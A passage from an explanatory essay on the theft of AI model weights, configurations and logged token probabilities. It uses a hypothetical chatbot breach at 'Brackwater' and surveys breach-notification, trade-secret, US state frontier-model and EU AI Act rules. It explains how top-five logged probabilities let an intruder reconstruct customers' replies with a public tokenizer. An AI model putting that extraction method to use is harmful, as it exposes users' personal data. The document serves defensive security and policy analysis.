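The table of logged probabilities contains customers' information. It lists five tokens for each step, and the token that the chatbot chose is usually one of them, so anyone with the public tokenizer can read most of the wording of the replies. Support replies often repeat the customer's name and claim details. If Brackwater had deleted its chats after a month but kept the probabilities for a year, the intruder could still have read most of the other 11 months of replies. At five replies per conversation and 150 tokens per reply, the table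 covers 225 million steps. Each step takes up 30 bytes, with four for each token's number and two for each probability, so the table is about 6.8 GB, 80 times the size of the adapter.

The probabilities would normally help a thief train an imitation, but here the thief already has the exact adapter. The probabilities also can't reveal anything new about the last layer, which is the same as in the public Llama model because Brackwater's adapter changes only the inner layers.

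For the same reason, the ranking test described earlier couldn't show whether a file posted online is Brackwater's adapter. Brackwater would have to compare the posted file with its own, byte by byte, or run both on the same prompts.

After closing the flaw, the staff should cancel the search key first, because a working key can lead to another theft. They also need to keep the database's access logs, even if a cleanup job would normally delete them that week. Without those logs, Brackwater couldn't distinguish the tables the intruder copied from those the intruder only could have copied. CodeWall's account of Lilli left that distinction unclear. The decision about retraining can wait a few days.

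If a thief stole the weights of a leading model, retiring the model would cost the developer most of its sales and leave the thief with a working copy. Retiring it makes sense only if attacks on the live service are the main worry. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer could protect outsiders better by using its own copy to find the same flaws and report them before the thief exploits them.

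### Three objections

Security staff at Brackwater, and at most companies that run a chatbot, should worry about user data more than about the model, because the harm from a leak of user data is more certain and more immediate. Brackwater's 40,000 customers are in danger now, while the stolen adapter might do no harm to anyone.

Harm from a chat leak is more certain, but for a developer of leading models, a small chance of a very large loss from a stolen model can outweigh it. Suppose a chat leak costs each of 40,000 people $50 in time and fraud, or $2 million in total, and a stolen model has a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to a $10 billion disaster. The average loss from the stolen model is then $10 million, five times as much. But if the chance is one in 10,000, the average is $1 million, and the chat leak is worse. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within a factor of ten, so the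 comparison can't settle which harm is bigger for those developers.

The second objection is that model leaks have caused few recorded losses, and NovelAI, Meta and Mistral all carried on after theirs. But three cases are too few to show that the risk is low. Even if each leak had a 63% chance of causing a disaster, three in a row would be harmless about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05), so three harmless leaks can't rule out a chance that high by the usual statistical standard. Nobody thinks the chance is anywhere near 63%.

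Those leaks also involved models that weren't far ahead of what people could soon download, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if a much stronger one leaked. Other thefts may never have become public, since companies can keep quiet about them, as OpenAI did in 2023. The incidents so far don't show great harm from leaked weights, so anyone who expects it has to argue from what the models can do.

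The third objection comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist and cryptographer, argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system except the key. By this principle, a chatbot whose safety depends on nobody knowing its layer count or system prompt is badly built. OWASP similarly says developers should not treat system prompts as secrets or use them as security controls.

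The objection is sound for designs and prompts. A company should assume that both will leak and put its protections elsewhere, for example in a server that checks whether a customer may see a claim before the chatbot can fetch it. Weights are more like a key because they are compact, hard to guess and enough to make a known design work. But Kerckhoffs also wanted users to be able to change the key whenever they liked, and a new key makes the old one useless for future messages. Replacing weights is expensive, and the old ones still run, so in this respect stolen weights are more like decoded messages than a key.

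### When the law requires a company to tell people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires notice of a breach only if it involves personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. The company must tell its national regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring notice to regulators only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours.

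Brackwater's chats are clearly personal data, and so are its logged probabilities, because they contain replies to named customers. The configuration isn't, unless the prompt includes someone's name. The adapter is harder to classify because it is a file of numbers in which nobody can look up a customer.

A model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, according to *Opinion 28/2024* of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries are both insignificant. Regulators judge this case by case, considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and they should consider people who were never supposed to have the model. A few months earlier, Hamburg's regulator had argued that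 large language models do not store personal data at all.

The opinion matters for a breach because a theft changes what someone is reasonably likely to do. Before the break-in, a stranger could only send questions to Brackwater's chatbot, but a thief who has the adapter can run any test on the adapter itself, and models tuned on customers' chats are especially exposed to such tests. Brackwater would struggle to show that the likelihood of extraction is insignificant, and certainly couldn't in 72 hours. The GDPR lets companies supply information in stages, so the safest course is to report the adapter along with the chats and send test results later. If the tests show a high risk, Brackwater must also contact the 3,000 former customers.

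American breach laws vary by state and tend to cover fewer kinds of information than European law. California's applies to a name stored with a listed item such as a Social Security number or medical information, or to a username or email address together with its password. A chat that describes a burglary and gives the customer's home address might contain nothing on the list. A company could therefore have to tell European customers about a breach but not American customers whose chats exposed the same kind of information.

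### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law protects the company that lost the files. In the US, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers information that has economic value because it isn't generally known, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. An EU directive from the same year has much the same test. Private model designs, weights, system prompts and reasoning traces could all qualify. The owner can sue the thief, and also anyone who acquires the files knowing they were stolen.

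Because a company must take reasonable measures to protect a secret, its own carelessness can weaken its claim. A company that left an adapter in a database with no password, as DeepSeek did with its logs, would have trouble arguing that it had tried to keep the adapter secret.

Publication is worse still, because information that everyone in the industry can read is no longer a trade secret, even if a thief published it. In 2004 a California appeals court reversed an order that had forbidden Andrew Bunner to post a program for unlocking DVDs, because the information had already spread widely online. The court noted that a brief or obscure posting might not have destroyed the secret, so a developer whose weights appear on a forum has a reason to demand their removal within hours. Once thousands of people have copies, the developer can still sue the thief for damages but has little chance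 of stopping strangers from using the model. Copyright might not help, because courts have not settled whether it protects weights.

American law also allows reverse engineering, so a rival who worked out a model's width from its public answers wouldn't have stolen a trade secret by that alone, though they might have broken the service's terms of use. Copying the same number from a stolen configuration file would be theft.

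### State laws on frontier models

Since 2025, three US states have passed laws that require developers of the largest models to report certain incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect on the same date, although many of its duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

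All three laws apply to a "frontier model", meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and define a "critical safety incident" in nearly identical words. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian law, shows that theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same condition. None of the definitions mentions a stolen design or stolen predictions.

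A developer could therefore lose the complete weights of its best model and not have to report it under these laws if nobody had been hurt. If someone is hurt later, the developer may not know that it has to report, because it gets no usage records from a thief's private copy.

New York's law was originally broader. The version the governor signed in December 2025 listed theft, inadvertent release and unauthorised access to weights among its safety incidents, according to the National Law Review. It did not require an injury. An early bill text from the New York State Senate required "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which the theft of a dangerous model might well have met on the day it happened. The 2026 amendment replaced the signed version, before it took effect, with wording close to California's.

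Another part of the definition could cover a theft that ends in disaster. Critical safety incidents also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the laws define as a risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The word "storage" suggests that poorly protected weights could qualify. But the damage must come from the model's own conduct, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. The developer's own loss from the theft wouldn't count, even if the weights were worth more than $1 billion. The Illinois law also excludes a fall in a company's share value from property damage.

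Developers must report a qualifying incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the report to go to an appropriate authority, such as the police. In Illinois, a large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

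The laws do cover weights before a theft. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers. Illinois will require an independent audit every year from 2028. A developer with weak security could face questions or a penalty even if no theft has occurred, particularly if it failed to follow its own framework.

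### The European rules

The EU's AI Act has wider security duties. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage from the Act, mentions accidental leaks and model theft, and suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets", which covers designs and, at least arguably, stored predictions. Article 55 (European Union, 2024) requires providers to protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. Both duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

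The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not mention theft. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on the definition covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but not general-purpose models.

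The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) fills most of the gap. Its safety and security chapter requires a developer to report a "serious cybersecurity breach" within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved. Such breaches include the exfiltration of weights, even if nobody is injured. The code defines exfiltration as unauthorised access to, or transfer of, "weights or associated assets" from secure storage, so a developer would also have to report an intruder who opened the file without copying it.

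The code does not define "associated assets". Model code and a configuration file would be natural examples, since a thief needs them to run the weights, so a theft of the design alone could be reportable. Prediction records fit the term less well because nobody needs them to run the model. They could still count if the break-in was serious enough, since the code uses "including" to introduce examples, not a full list.

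After its first report, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident is resolved when the developer has taken steps to repair the harm "if possible" and to reduce the remaining risk. A developer could therefore resolve an incident while the thief still has the weights. This is realistic, because otherwise no theft of weights could ever be resolved.

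The code also ends the duty to protect weights once the developer has published or securely deleted them. A developer is exempt too if its model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. These exemptions follow from the code's purpose, which is to limit danger to the public rather than to protect developers from losses.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as voluntary. Developers that don't sign, as Meta chose not to in 2025, must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models from August 2, 2026. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a reporting template for these models with the same five-day deadline for stolen weights,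 so a developer that hasn't signed may still have to report a theft.

### Which thefts the rules cover

| Rule | Weights | Design only | Prediction records only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR breach notice | If the model contains personal data | No, unless the files name someone | If they contain or reveal users' text |
| Trade-secret law | Yes, while secret | Yes, while secret | Yes, if secret and valuable |
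| California, New York and Illinois | Only if death or injury results, or a catastrophe follows | No, short of a catastrophe | No, short of a catastrophe |
| EU AI Act, by its own definition | Only if it leads to one of the listed harms | The same | The same |
| EU code of practice | Yes, within five days | Possibly, as an "associated asset" | Unlikely, unless the breach is serious in itself |

Unlike the other rules, trade-secret law lets the developer sue and doesn't require it to tell anyone about the theft. The theft of design details from OpenAI's staff forum would probably still not be reportable in any of the three states today. In Europe, it would depend on whether the posts were associated assets, or whether the break-in counted as serious for some other reason.

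Brackwater would have nothing to report under the frontier-model rules. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, by a common rule of thumb. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 70.6 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.4 × 10²⁴ operations. This is roughly one-sixteenth of the American threshold and below the European one. Training the adapter added very little. Most companies that run a chatbot on someone else's model are in the same position, so they must report a breach only when it exposes personal data or when a contract or industry rule requires it.

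The public may not learn much even about the thefts that developers report. California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, partly because a report could reveal trade secrets or weaknesses that another attacker could use. State agencies will publish anonymised summaries instead, starting from January 1, 2027 in California, a year later in New York and in 2029 in Illinois.
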